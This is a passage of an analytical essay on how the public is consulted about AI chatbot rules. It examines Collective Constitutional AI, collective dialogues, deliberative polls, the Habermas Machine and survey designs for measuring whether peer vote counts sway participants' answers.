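Huang and colleagues chose their 1,002 participants to match the US adult population in age, gender, income and geography. They accepted only people who had recently discussed generative AI and read news about it, because pilot studies without this filter had produced a lot of spam. The sample therefore represents adults who already paid some attention to AI.

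The instructions invited people to help pick rules for a chatbot and told them the rules came from "people like you". Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding their own, or on all of them if there were fewer than 30. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 votes per person. (Huang and colleagues give the average per person as 34, which is actually the average per statement.) The Collective Intelligence Project's moderators then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and requests that training couldn't satisfy, which left 275 statements.

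The 30-vote rule reduced duplicates and nonsense, but once the pool was large enough, it also meant that everyone had read at least 30 proposals before writing one. Urano and Thompson found that people who read someone else's evaluation of a photograph borrowed its details but didn't adjust their ratings to match. If voters on AI rules are similar, reading statements may have influenced what they proposed more than how they voted. The moderators also removed one hint about popularity when they deleted duplicates, because a voter who sees the same idea five times may conclude that many people hold it.

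It is unclear whether voters saw any results. The screenshot in the paper shows instructions and a voting box, with no chart or percentages. This is some evidence that the results display was off, but a chart could have appeared elsewhere on the page. Huang and colleagues also published a picture of the interface in their 2023 account for Anthropic, but they call it a "stylized depiction", so it isn't reliable evidence of what was on the screen. Neither account states the display setting. They released the anonymised votes and the code for selecting statements, but these don't show what voters saw.

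The paper does not say whether participants could see the visualization, so readers cannot tell whether participants cast the 38,252 votes without seeing how others voted. Reporting the setting would probably have been enough, because The Computational Democracy Project's *Conversation Configuration* lists "Participants can see the visualization" as a single option.

### Whether the seed statements mattered

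The researchers wrote 21 seed statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. To cover a range of views, they included opposing statements, such as one that put the common good first and another that put individual liberty first. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that the seeds made a material difference, because the pool grew to 275 statements and only the first few voters would have been especially likely to see the seeds.

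"The first few" is probably an underestimate. If the 275 statements include the seeds and the other 254 arrived at a steady rate, the seeds would still have been 21 of about 85 statements a quarter of the way through, after about 250 people had voted, and 21 of 148 halfway through. Polis gives new statements a better chance of appearing, which would have reduced the seeds' share of what people saw. But any accepted statement can appear to any participant at any time, according to The Computational Democracy Project's *Semi Randomly*. Small and colleagues also report that early statements get more than their share of votes.

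The researchers' own pilots also suggest that seeds have an effect. When they provided none, participants were often confused and proposed statements outside the scope of the exercise. The seeds were meant to show people what kind of statement to write. Participants may have learned only the format from them, but an example of a good rule usually also suggests what rules should be about.

The best evidence comes from comparing the seeds with the 75 principles in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*. Nine of the 21 seeds reappear there, some merged with similar statements from participants:

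| Seed statement, shortened | Based on Anthropic's constitution? |
|---|---|
| Be as helpful to the user as possible | No |
| Don't say racist or sexist things | No |
| Don't cause harm to the user or anyone else | No |
| Don't give information without being very confident in it | No |
| Don't be threatening or aggressive | Yes |
| Act in accordance with universal human equality | Yes |
| Respect human rights to freedom, equality and fair treatment | Yes |
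| Don't endorse torture, slavery or cruelty | Yes |
| Don't act in a way that might threaten humanity | Yes |

This comparison partly supports the researchers. Nine of the 21 seeds (43%) reached the cut-off, compared with at most slightly under half of all the statements, because the median score of 0.70 was below the cut-off. Voters therefore don't seem to have favoured the seeds. They turned down seeds about obedience to the user, support for democracy and the needs of marginalised communities.

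But the seeds affected what people voted on. Nine of the 75 principles (12%) came wholly or partly from them. Participants might have proposed some of these ideas anyway, and several submitted their own statements about racism and harm, perhaps after reading the seeds. They would have been less likely to independently propose a rule against endorsing torture, slavery or cruelty, wording that appeared in Anthropic's own constitution.

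This also affects Huang and colleagues' comparison of the two constitutions, which they found to overlap by about half. One of their two examples of similar principles, the one on human rights, came from a statement that they had based on Anthropic's constitution and put into the vote themselves. The five principles that came from such seeds are too few to explain an overlap of half, but they make the agreement look more independent than it was.

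### What a small shift could do to the result

The 0.723 cut-off applies to group-aware consensus, which multiplies the estimated agreement in each opinion group. Small and colleagues estimate agreement within a group as:

(1 + number who agree) / (2 + number who vote)

The extra 1 and 2 keep the estimate near one half until a statement has received enough votes. People who pass count as voters, so changing a vote from "pass" to "agree" raises the score as much as changing it from "disagree" to "agree".

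Suppose an estimated 82% of one group and 86% of the other agree with a statement when everyone votes blind. Its score is 0.82 × 0.86 = 0.705, so it fails. If a visible vote count raised agreement by three percentage points in each group, the score would be 0.85 × 0.89 = 0.757, and the statement would pass. For that to happen, about one in six of those who hadn't agreed in the first group, and about one in five in the second, would have to change their minds.

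A three-point rise in just one group would also be enough, since 0.85 × 0.86 = 0.731. But if a chart of the groups raised one by three points and lowered the other by three, the score would hardly change. A display could therefore divide people without changing which rules are selected.

The researchers set the cut-off at 0.723 because that was where they reached 95 distinct ideas in the ranking. If seeing vote counts had raised agreement with every popular statement equally, the cut-off would have risen too, and mostly the same statements would have passed. Knowing what others chose changes the constitution when it helps some statements more than others. For example, showing participants a short list of popular statements might raise agreement with those statements, though most of them would probably have passed anyway.

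Chance could also have decided the outcome for a statement this close to the cut-off. The 275 statements averaged at most 139 votes each, or about 70 from each group if the groups were equal in size. With 70 votes, an agreement of 84% has a margin of error of about nine points. If this statement had narrowly made it into the constitution, an organiser couldn't have told whether the reason was conformity, chance or settled opinion.

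Adding one borderline principle would probably make little difference to a model's results on standard tests, since even replacing the whole constitution had limited effects. Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitution, using the public's for one and Anthropic's for the other. The models performed almost identically in language and mathematics, and people found them about equally helpful, though the public's version showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. These tests may have missed some differences, however. The researchers used the same training prompts for both models, which they now think was probably a mistake, because some of the public's principles may not have applied to any of those prompts.

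Some of the winning principles were also too vague to change much. One is to choose the response with "the most good qualities", and another is to choose the response that is "most acceptable". Almost anyone can agree with these, even if they want different things from the model.

Connor (2026), in *Computing consensus*, argues that Polis produces "illusions of consensus" because it finds patterns in separate votes, whereas consensus normally means agreement that people reach by talking. Connor quotes the leader of a Dutch civic association who gave up Polis after one trial because he saw no substantive connection between the statements on which the software had found consensus. This objection is the opposite of the worry about conformity, since it implies that participants influenced one another too little. Connor relied mainly on press coverage and the developers' public statements, but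 also consulted raw data from Polis conversations. The argument is about what the developers mean by consensus, so it doesn't settle whether participants' agreement was genuine. It does identify a choice for organisers between separate votes, which are better evidence of what each person thinks, and discussion, which can show what people would agree on after talking.

### Three other ways to consult the public

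Three other projects asked the public about AI behaviour and differed in how much they let participants see of one another's views. Collective dialogues are moderated exchanges of short written answers, which people can join live or complete in their own time. The moral graph records which values people judge to be wiser than others. OpenAI gathered public input on its Model Spec in a way that was closer to a conventional survey.

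| Process | What participants saw from others | When they saw it | Whether a blind answer was kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Proposed rules; vote counts unknown | Before voting or proposing a rule | Not for proposals; unknown for votes |
| Live collective dialogues, 2023 | Written answers, then levels of agreement | After answering each question | Yes, for the first question |
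| Collective dialogues in people's own time, 2023 | Earlier participants' written answers | After answering each question | Yes, for the first question |
| Moral graph, 2023 | Values that other people had described | After describing their own | Yes |
| OpenAI's Model Spec survey, 2025 | No other participants' answers | Never | Yes |

Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) ran three trials of collective dialogues as part of an OpenAI programme on democratic input, and report them in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*. The trials produced guidelines for how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. Each trial took about two weeks, cost around $10,000 and involved at least 1,500 Americans.

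In a collective dialogue, participants write an answer to an open question. They then read some of the other participants' answers, vote on whether they agree with them, and choose between pairs of answers. In the live version, each participant next sees what fraction of the group agrees with her answer, along with a selection of representative answers. People who take part in their own time don't see these results.

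Suppose the first question is whether a chatbot should ever suggest exercises for a sore knee. A live participant writes that it should, and then learns that 30% of the group agrees with her. She answered before learning this, so it couldn't influence that answer. But if the next question asks how cautious a chatbot should be about medicine in general, she answers it knowing she was in the minority. Someone who takes part in her own time has also read other people's answers by the second question, but doesn't know how popular they were.

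The percentage that participants see during a live dialogue may also be partly a prediction. With hundreds of people in a dialogue, each votes on only a small fraction of the answers, and the platform estimates the remaining votes from those cast. If the estimate is wrong, people may adjust their later answers to match a majority that doesn't exist.

After the first dialogue in each trial, GPT-4 turned widely supported answers into draft rules, and experts revised them. A second group of participants commented on the draft and gave reasons for and against it. About 1,000 new people then voted, and between 75% and 81% of them supported the guidelines. The process called for showing these voters the reasons that earlier participants had most agreed with before measuring their support. The percentages therefore measure support after voters had seen some of their peers' arguments, and support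 without those arguments may have been higher or lower.

In the final dialogues, Konya and colleagues asked people whether they supported a policy, then asked again after they had judged each of its clauses. Support rose every time. They treat this as basic evidence that people had deliberated. But judging the clauses also made people read the policy more closely, and there was no comparison group that only answered twice, so the rise doesn't show that anyone was following their peers. In the earlier dialogues, the share of people who thought the public had useful insights about how AI should answer difficult questions also rose. That is harder to interpret, because people who have just spent time advising on a policy have a reason to think such advice is useful.

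The moral graph puts less weight on how many people hold a view. Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman tested it with 500 Americans in 2023 and published a paper on it in 2024. A chatbot interviewed each participant about what mattered to them in a difficult situation, such as advising someone who is considering an abortion, and summarised the answer as a value. Participants later read about a person who had moved from one value to another, and judged whether that person had become wiser. When enough participants agreed that the person had, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second.

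In the sore knee example, one value might be "send people to a doctor" and another "help people judge when they need a doctor". If most participants thought that someone who moved from the first value to the second had become wiser, the arrow would point to the second, even if more people had originally described the first.

Participants gave their initial value blind, before seeing anyone else's, although the chatbot's questions may have influenced it. The later judgements require showing participants other people's values, but not how popular each value is. A story about someone who changes their mind may still suggest that the change was an improvement. The researchers report that 89% of participants considered the final graph fair. This shows that participants accepted the result, but they could have done so even if the stories had influenced it.

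OpenAI's survey kept participants the most separate. They ranked chatbot replies and explained their choices without seeing how others had ranked them, so they could not learn from one another.

### Who writes the rules now

None of these processes decided the rules for a leading company's main models. Huang and colleagues trained a small experimental model to follow the public's constitution, while Claude, Anthropic's product, continued to use a constitution that employees had curated. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the public exercise, on respect for disability rights.

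Claude's current constitution, from 2026, is also the work of Anthropic's staff, Claude models and other contributors, not of a public vote. OpenAI's staff write the Model Spec, and they decided which changes suggested by the 2025 survey to adopt. If peer information had shifted some survey answers, it could have affected which changes the staff considered.

Public votes may have a more direct effect on models that communities adapt for themselves. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Models* describes a prototype that lets any group write a constitution together and use it to shape an open-source model. In a small group, one vote can decide whether a rule passes. Suppose that 40 people form two opinion groups of 20, and that 17 people in one group and 18 in the other agree with a rule. The rule's group-aware consensus is 18/22 × 19/22, or about 0.71, which would miss a cut-off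 of 0.723. If one more person in the first group agreed after seeing the tally, the score would rise to about 0.75 and the rule would pass.

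## Deliberation studies, where hearing others is meant to change answers

In that group of 40, the rule passes if one more person agrees after seeing the tally. Whether this improves the constitution depends on why that person changed their answer. People who run surveys usually worry about such changes. People who run deliberations bring participants together to hear facts and one another's reasons, hoping their answers will change, and treat the later answers as the better record of what participants think.

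### Why a second answer might be better

Someone who answers alone may not know whom a rule would hurt. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the US system for allocating donated kidneys. In the early 2000s, the system took account of how long patients had waited and how many years of life a transplant was likely to add. Both criteria sound sensible, but critics objected that the system might be unfair to older patients and might not account for some cases being more urgent than others. Revising the system took 20 years and included public consultations in which patients, doctors and other citizens discussed the problem. The new formula weighs ten factors.

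In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) argue that people who disagree about a policy can still agree that balanced discussion is a fair way to form opinions about it. They add that participants learn new facts and change their minds mainly because they recognise good reasons. Critics dispute this last claim because participants also find out how many others are on each side.

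### Deliberative polls and Delphi rounds

The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling in the 1980s to find out what the public would think if it had time to consider an issue properly. It has four steps:

1. Organisers recruit a random, representative sample and ask for their opinions on a set of proposals.
2. Participants read a briefing that outside experts have checked for balance, with arguments for and against each proposal.
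3. They discuss the proposals in small groups and put questions to experts who disagree with one another.
4. They answer the original questions again.

Organisers often poll a control group twice as well, because people's answers change between surveys even when they have read and discussed nothing.

AI companies have begun to sponsor these polls. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, which are systems that act on a user's behalf, in a forum that involved Meta, Microsoft and four other companies. *People Shaping AI*, by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports that participants preferred to use agents for low-risk tasks but were open to medical and financial uses with safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completes it. A yes-or-no vote on medical agents would have missed this condition. The lab's *A National Deliberation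 on AI Policies* describes a poll on AI regulation held a month earlier, which compared the answers of 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado with those of control groups of 273 and 67.

In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, a panel of experts answers the same questions separately. A coordinator then sends everyone an anonymous summary, typically the median answer and the range that covers the middle half of the panel, and asks them to answer again. Experts outside that range often have to give reasons, which the coordinator passes on without names. The rounds continue until the answers stop changing much.

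Anonymity lets a junior doctor contradict a famous one without embarrassment. But the summary also gives everyone the same number to move towards, and an expert can avoid writing a justification by moving into the middle range. As with annotators, that number is more useful for a question of fact, such as how often an exercise injures a sore knee, than for judging how cautious a chatbot should sound.

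### What changed in Stanford's online polls

In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) used three deliberative polls on Stanford's online platform to try to tell whether participants who changed their answers had reconsidered or conformed. Groups of 5 to 12 people talk by video, while software queues speakers and limits each turn to 45 seconds.

| Event | Topic | Participants | Control group |
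|---|---|---|---|
| Shaping Our Future, 2021 | US political, climate and economic reforms | 617 | None |
| Meta Community Forum, 2022 | Safety in virtual reality spaces | 6,342 in 32 countries | 6,101 |
| Meta Community Forum, 2023 | Generative AI | 1,529 in 4 countries | 1,094 |

Participants answered on a scale from 0 to 10. Suppose Ana starts at 7 and Ben at 4. If they end at 6 and 5, they have moved closer together, but Ana still supports the proposal more than Ben does. If they end at 5 and 6, they are equally close but have changed places. Goyal and colleagues argue that when everyone drifts towards the middle in the original order, this may be conformity, whereas a change of order suggests that people reconsidered the issue. They measure this with Kendall's tau:

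τ = (pairs of people who keep their order − pairs who change places) / all pairs

Tau is 1 if no pair of people changes order and 0 if half of all pairs do. In 2022, its median across 71 questions was 0.248 for people who deliberated and 0.296 for the control group. In 2023, the medians across 44 questions were 0.327 and 0.385. On more than 90% of questions in each year, tau was lower for the people who deliberated than for the control group.

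The difference is consistent but small. A tau of 0.248 means that 62% of pairs kept their order, and 0.296 means that 65% did. About 35 in 100 pairs changed places in the control group, which had no discussion, and deliberation added only two or three more. The control group also had no briefing and heard no experts, so the difference measures the effect of the whole event rather than of hearing other participants alone.

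A change of order also doesn't rule out conformity, because participants were in hundreds of different groups. Suppose Ana starts at 6 in a group where everyone else is at 2, and Ben starts at 4 in a group where everyone else is at 8. If each moves halfway towards the others, Ana ends at 4 and Ben at 6, so their order reverses even though neither has heard a reason.

In 2022, disagreement grew on 28 of the 71 questions among people who deliberated, compared with 2 in the control group. In 2023 it grew on 4 of 44, compared with 1. This is harder to explain by conformity, because disagreement should have shrunk if people had moved towards the average of their group. Discussion seems to have given some people reasons to disagree more.

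For the 2021 event, the researchers could match what people said in each group to how its members' opinions changed. They had AI models rate 6,232 statements for how far each supported the proposal (0 to 2) and how well the speaker backed it up with examples (1 to 5). Where average support was one point higher, the group's opinion moved 1.60 points further towards the proposal. This link was stronger where speakers backed up their statements better with examples, rising to about 2.07 points in groups whose rating for examples was one point above average. Whether the statements contained new ideas made no detectable difference.

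On average, 28% of a group's members said nothing about a given proposal, but their opinions also moved with the support they had heard, by 1.19 points. Because they hadn't spoken, they can't have talked themselves into a position, but they could have been following either the arguments or the number of people who made them. The role of examples favours the first explanation. The second also has some support, because what a group says aloud gives listeners a rough count of supporters, and familiar arguments seemed to carry as much weight as new ones. The study had no control group, so the researchers couldn't rule out that the briefing had changed people's minds before anyone spoke, and they do not claim to have shown cause and effect.

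### vTaiwan's workshop on AI rules

Unlike Stanford's participants, people at a vTaiwan workshop on AI regulation in December 2024 saw where opinions differed before they began their discussion. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (Yang and Bachmann, 2025) describes the workshop, which was part of vTaiwan's citizen-led consultation process in Taiwan. Beforehand, 104 people voted on statements in Polis, which sorted the voters into five opinion groups. The organisers made a diagram of the issues that divided these groups and showed it to the 44 people who came to the workshop, some of whom had also voted online.

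The participants then rated each of the five most divisive statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), heard from people with different views, and rated the statement again.

Average support for governments preventing AI from reinforcing stereotypes rose from −0.17 (slight disagreement) to 0.69 (clear support). Average support for AI companies disclosing their algorithms and data fell from −0.03 to −0.34. Fifty-three percent of participants changed their rating of the disclosure statement, and the spread of those ratings shrank by a quarter. Only 30% changed their view on whether the market should deal with AI's effects on industry, and the spread of those ratings shrank by 5%.

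Support for compulsory disclosure fell, so participants didn't become keener on every form of regulation. They also agreed strongly that they had learned new perspectives, with an average of 1.60 on the same scale. But they had chosen to attend, and no comparison group rated the statements twice without a discussion. The votes also appeared on a screen as people cast them. Yang and Bachmann warn that this may have biased people towards the prevailing opinion, and suggest some secret voting when the stakes are high. Participants who changed their ratings may have been persuaded by a speaker or influenced by the votes on the screen.

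### The Habermas Machine

Another approach is to let a model carry opinions between participants, who never speak to one another. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested such a system at Google DeepMind. They called it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher known for his theory of public discussion. A group of about five people considers a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

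1. Each person privately writes a short opinion, usually with reasons.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each person would rank them, and the system selects drafts by running an election with these predicted rankings.
3. The participants rank the selected drafts themselves, and the winner goes back to the group.
4. Each person privately criticises the winning statement. The system writes new versions, and the group ranks those.

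The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. In 56% of comparisons, participants preferred the machine's statements to ones written by other participants whom the researchers had trained as mediators.

People's own opinions also moved closer together. The researchers measured a group's agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side, so a 3–2 split scores 20 and a 4–1 split scores 60. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, equivalent to one person joining the majority in one of every five groups. In the first set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%.

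In the most useful comparison, another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions but saw no group statement, and their agreement did not change. Reading others' opinions, often with their reasons, was therefore not enough to bring people together, but something about the group statement was. The statement may have explained both sides' reasons better than the participants had. Or it may have shown each person what position the group would accept, which is itself a form of peer information. The experiment can't separate these explanations, which would require showing some groups a statement that they believed was their own group's but that came from strangers.

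The initial majority grew in 29–32% of discussions, and the initial minority grew in 20–26%. The statements don't seem to have been biased against minorities. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. Groups that saw more statements on the majority's side were also no more likely to move towards it.

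Several philosophers and political theorists object to the system's aim rather than the data. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the system overvalues agreement, confines participation to a private space and reduces people to writing and rating opinions. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator can produce. As *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises the argument, Habermas himself did not think discussion should be designed to reach consensus. Tessler and colleagues partly anticipated this by suggesting that people may endorse a statement because it describes the group's disagreement fairly, even if they don't share every view in it.

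The privacy that Palomo Hernández criticises has an advantage for collecting preferences, because nobody has to contradict a confident speaker. The objection about agreement is more serious, because a developer who trains a model on the final statement learns what a group could accept, which may differ from what any member wanted. Tessler and colleagues point out in their later paper that designers can change the voting rule to give minorities more weight. The trade-off can therefore be adjusted, though somebody still has to choose the rule.

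### Accepting a decision that goes the other way

Disclosure may help even when it changes nobody's opinion. Political scientists call people's willingness to accept a decision they opposed "losers' consent". *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether learning about other people's experiences increases this willingness.

In one study, 181 Americans voted on three proposals about work, such as a minimum wage of $30 an hour. About half then saw a chart that placed people by how strongly an AI model predicted they would support the proposal. These participants could click on a person to hear recorded extracts from an interview about that person's life and work. Finally, each participant was told the result, which the researchers had always set to go against that participant's vote.

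The chart raised trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of it by 0.77. If trust follows a bell curve, an increase of 0.71 would move an average participant above about three-quarters of those who hadn't seen the chart. Willingness to abide by the decision rose by 0.34, but this result fell just short of statistical significance at the usual threshold. Support for the policies did not measurably change.

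These figures apply to people who had not given an interview. The chart's estimated effect on trust was only about 0.18 among those who had spent 45 minutes describing their experiences to an AI interviewer. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested and so reacted worse to losing. That is discouraging for public consultations, which often ask a lot of participants.

Higher trust doesn't show that a result is accurate. The researchers chose which people appeared on the chart so that the apparent majority matched the staged result, and participants came to trust a vote that never took place. The chart also combined predicted support with personal stories, so it isn't clear which of them raised trust.

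People's sense of fairness can also depend on whom they talk with. In *Effects of Moderation and Opinion Heterogeneity*, Perrault and Zhang (2019) had 510 Singaporeans discuss population policy online for three weeks. Participants placed mainly with opponents of current policy considered that policy less legitimate than other participants did. Heavier moderation also lowered perceived legitimacy, although organisers often use moderation to make discussions fairer.

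A survey in which participants never learn what others think, such as OpenAI's, may miss this gain in acceptance. But participants in Fulay and colleagues' study voted before they saw the chart, so an organiser can record blind votes first and then show people the results and the stories behind them.

### Considered or distorted preferences

Critics of deliberation say it can replace people's own preferences with those of the group, or of whoever speaks most. Yang and Bachmann also studied a committee of citizens in Winterthur, Switzerland, that awarded arts grants. One member reported that "the stronger voices sometimes had more say". The organisers had suggested allocating half the budget by discussion and half by an algorithm based on members' individual votes. The committee kept that split, and 81% of members said afterwards that they would choose it again. The researchers acknowledge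 that this may have been a default effect.

The mix of people in a group also matters. Goyal and colleagues cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's finding that like-minded people become more extreme when they talk to one another. They also cite a review of 80 papers, of which about half found more polarisation after deliberation and about half found less. An organiser could therefore get different "considered" preferences from the same people by grouping them differently.

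Defenders reply that participants in deliberative polls do learn facts, and that Democrats and Republicans usually end up closer together. In the four US polls that Hewitt and colleagues analysed, the gap between the parties shrank by 0.31 points on a 0-to-10 scale. But people can learn facts and still change their answers for other reasons, and the gap would also shrink if people merely wanted to get along.

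Hewitt and colleagues designed their own experiment to evaluate chatbots, but it offers better evidence for the defenders. They asked 4,088 Americans about proposals from the four polls. Most participants then discussed the proposals with a chatbot, while a control group chatted about travel. Discussing a proposal with a chatbot tended to move opinions in the same direction as the earlier deliberative poll had, while chatting about travel did not. Participants talking to a chatbot had no group to please, so at least some of the movement in deliberative polls probably comes from information and arguments.

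However, the chatbots did not reduce the gap between the parties. This part of the effect may depend on meeting opponents in person or on video, and could come from hearing their reasons or wanting their approval.

Further experiments could tell these explanations apart, because they predict different results:

| Test | If reasons changed people's minds | If people followed the group |
|---|---|---|
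| Ask for the second answer in private | It matches what they said in the group | Some people return to their first answer |
| Ask again months later | Most of the change remains | Much of the change fades once the group is gone |
| Show other people the totals without reasons | They change little | They change about as much |
| Show other people the reasons without totals | They change about as much | They change little |

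No single test would be enough. Asking people to answer privately shows whether they only went along with the majority in public, but not whether they trusted it without thinking it through. Whether a change lasts is also an unreliable test, because people may keep a new answer only because they feel bound by what they said, or drop it because they forgot a good argument.

The second polls in Stanford's events and the Habermas Machine experiments come close to the first test, because participants recorded their opinions in a survey instead of announcing them to the group. The condition in which people read one another's opinions without a group statement comes close to the last test. Agreement did not rise among these people, but the reasons they read may still have changed their minds, because agreement can stay the same when arguments persuade people in opposite directions. Neither Goyal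 and colleagues nor Tessler and colleagues showed a group only the totals, so they can't say how much of the change would have happened if participants had learned only which side was winning.

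## Survey designs that measure or prevent the effect

An organiser can measure how much vote counts affect annotators' answers by showing the counts to a randomly chosen group and not to the rest. The choice has to be random because, if annotators could decide whether to look, those who looked might be the ones who were already unsure, and their answers would differ for that reason too.

### A blind group and a large enough sample

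The effect of the peer information is then the difference between the two groups:

effect = share choosing A after seeing the peer information − share choosing A blind

Suppose the true shares are 65% and 60%. In small groups, chance alone could easily produce or hide a gap of five points. The number of people needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p2 − p1)²

Here p1 and p2 are the two shares. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. For a rise from 60% to 65%, the formula gives about 1,470 people per group. Detecting a rise to 70% requires about 350 per group, and detecting a rise to 62% requires about 9,300.

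*Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2021) reviews studies in which economists gave people facts and measured the effect. It recommends at least 700 people per group, which is enough to detect a rise from 60% to just over 67%.

These numbers are based on the assumption that nobody in the study affects anyone else. A live count breaks this assumption, because each answer changes what the next person sees. An organiser can avoid the problem by first collecting answers from people who haven't seen anyone else's, then displaying only figures calculated from those answers. This also protects respondents, who may not notice when a majority exists because people copied one another. Richardson, Davis and Keil, in *Agenda setting and The Emperor's New Clothes*, describe experiments in which people trusted a unanimous group just as much when its members had heard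 one another's answers as when they had answered privately.

### Figures that vary at random

To measure how the effect depends on the size of a majority, an organiser has to show different figures to different people. These figures can't be real vote counts, because a popular reply may also be the better one. Across many pairs, annotators would then seem to follow the counts even if they never looked at them.

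Researchers have often solved this with false figures, such as the fake votes on the news site. A company that deceives its annotators may lose their trust. One honest alternative is to show each new annotator a random sample of real votes. Suppose 60% of blind annotators chose reply A. For each new annotator, the organiser draws five of those blind answers at random and reports them, for example as "Of five randomly chosen annotators, four chose A". About 34% of new annotators would see at least four votes for A, 9% would see at least four for B, and the rest would see a 3–2 split. Because chance alone decides which sample each annotator sees for a given pair, any systematic difference in their answers must come from the sample. However, five votes may persuade people less than a percentage based on hundreds.

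Haaland and colleagues describe another honest method, which is to tell respondents how likely a message is to be true. For example, an organiser could explain that a computer reverses the message one time in three, then display "Most annotators chose A". Haaland and colleagues warn that such messages feel artificial and make it easier for people to believe only what suits them.

Some researchers give every group a different true figure, so that differences between groups cannot come from only some of them having received a number. A developer deciding whether to display a count at all still needs a group that sees no count.

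### Asking the same person twice

In a two-step design, each respondent answers blind, then sees what others chose and answers again. The organiser keeps the blind answer and can also see who switched and in which direction. This would reveal bandwagon and underdog effects that cancel out in the totals.

Comparing people with themselves also removes much of the random variation between people. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, calculated that a study might need 200 to 600 respondents instead of about 1,000 to detect a modest effect. The size of the reduction depends on how closely people's first and second answers match. It also assumes that the extra question doesn't cause respondents to drop out, as *Balancing Precision and Retention in Experimental Design* points out.

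The organiser also needs a control group, as in deliberative polls, which here answers twice without seeing anything in between. If 12 in 100 annotators switch from B to A after seeing their peers' choices, but 5 in 100 in the control group also switch, the peer information accounts for only about seven of the 12 switches.

The main objection to asking twice is that people like to appear consistent. Deutsch and Gerard's students stuck more firmly to answers they had written down, and an annotator who has already chosen B may resist a vote count that would have swayed her before. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) tested how much this matters in six political experiments with 13,163 Americans, randomly varying whether people answered once or twice. Asking twice made the measured effects slightly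 smaller, whereas Clifford and colleagues had found no significant difference. Jordan and colleagues still recommend asking twice in most cases because the gain in precision usually outweighs the bias. None of their experiments displayed a vote count, so the pressure for consistency could be stronger or weaker in annotation.

A company might also have every annotator work under both conditions, with half of them seeing counts in the first batch of comparisons and half in the second. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, work out when the two batches can be combined. The first batch is an ordinary randomised experiment. In the second, people may still be affected by what happened in the first, which gives:

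combined estimate = true effect + (carryover in the blind-first group − carryover in the count-first group) / 2

Suppose the true effect of showing counts is 10 points. Annotators who saw counts first have learned that their colleagues like cautious replies, and they still choose those replies 6 points more often after the counts are removed. Annotators who began blind are used to relying on their own judgement, so counts shift their choices by only 8 points. The second batch therefore shows an effect of 2 points, the difference between 8 and 6, and averaging it with the first batch's 10 gives a combined estimate of 6.

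Researchers often run a significance test for carryover and combine the batches if the result is not significant. Liu and Zhang show that this is unsafe. They took one of Clifford and colleagues' experiments, which had an effect of about 0.28 on a three-point scale, and added an artificial carryover of 0.20 to one group. This moved the combined estimate by 0.10, but the test did not detect it. They advise researchers to justify the assumption of equal carryover from knowledge of the subject, and to report how much unequal carryover would overturn the result. The assumption is hard to defend for vote counts, because people can't be made to forget what their colleagues preferred, so it is safer to base conclusions on the first batch.

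A later survey without the count on screen can show whether a change lasts. In one experiment that Haaland and colleagues review, people who saw a professional forecast moved their estimates of recession risk 32% of the way towards it. Two weeks later, their estimates were only 13% of the way from where they started to the forecast. Some researchers present the later survey as an unrelated study to make respondents less likely to give the answer they think the researchers want. If 30% of people don't return, a study needs to start with 1,000 people per group to have 700 at the end.

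### Asking what others would choose

After an annotator chooses a reply, but before she sees what others chose, the organiser can also ask her to guess what percentage of other annotators would choose reply A. Her guess helps to explain how she reacts to a real figure later. On learning that 60% chose A, someone who expected 40% may move towards A, while someone who expected 80% may move away from it. These shifts could cancel out, leaving an average effect close to zero.

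Guesses about others can also be used to reward honesty. In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum, a way of scoring answers that nobody can check, such as opinions and tastes. As *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) explains, each respondent gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. She earns more if her answer turns out to be more common than people predicted:

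score = ln(actual share giving her answer / average predicted share) + prediction score

The average here is a geometric mean. The prediction score is the sum, over all the answers, of the actual share multiplied by ln(her predicted share / actual share). It is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

Suppose 100 annotators compare the two knee replies. Sixty choose A and predict that 25% of people will choose B. The other forty choose B and predict that 45% will.

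| | Annotators who chose A | Annotators who chose B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual share giving this answer | 60% | 40% |
| Average predicted share | 66.2% | 31.6% |
| Score for the answer | −0.099 | 0.235 |
| Score for the prediction | −0.054 | −0.005 |
| Total | −0.153 | 0.230 |

B is the minority answer, but it wins because it is more popular than people expected. Annotators who preferred A would have scored higher by lying, but they couldn't have known this in advance. Someone who prefers A has her own reaction as extra evidence that people like A. She therefore expects A to be more common than the average person predicts, and so expects an honest answer to score best.

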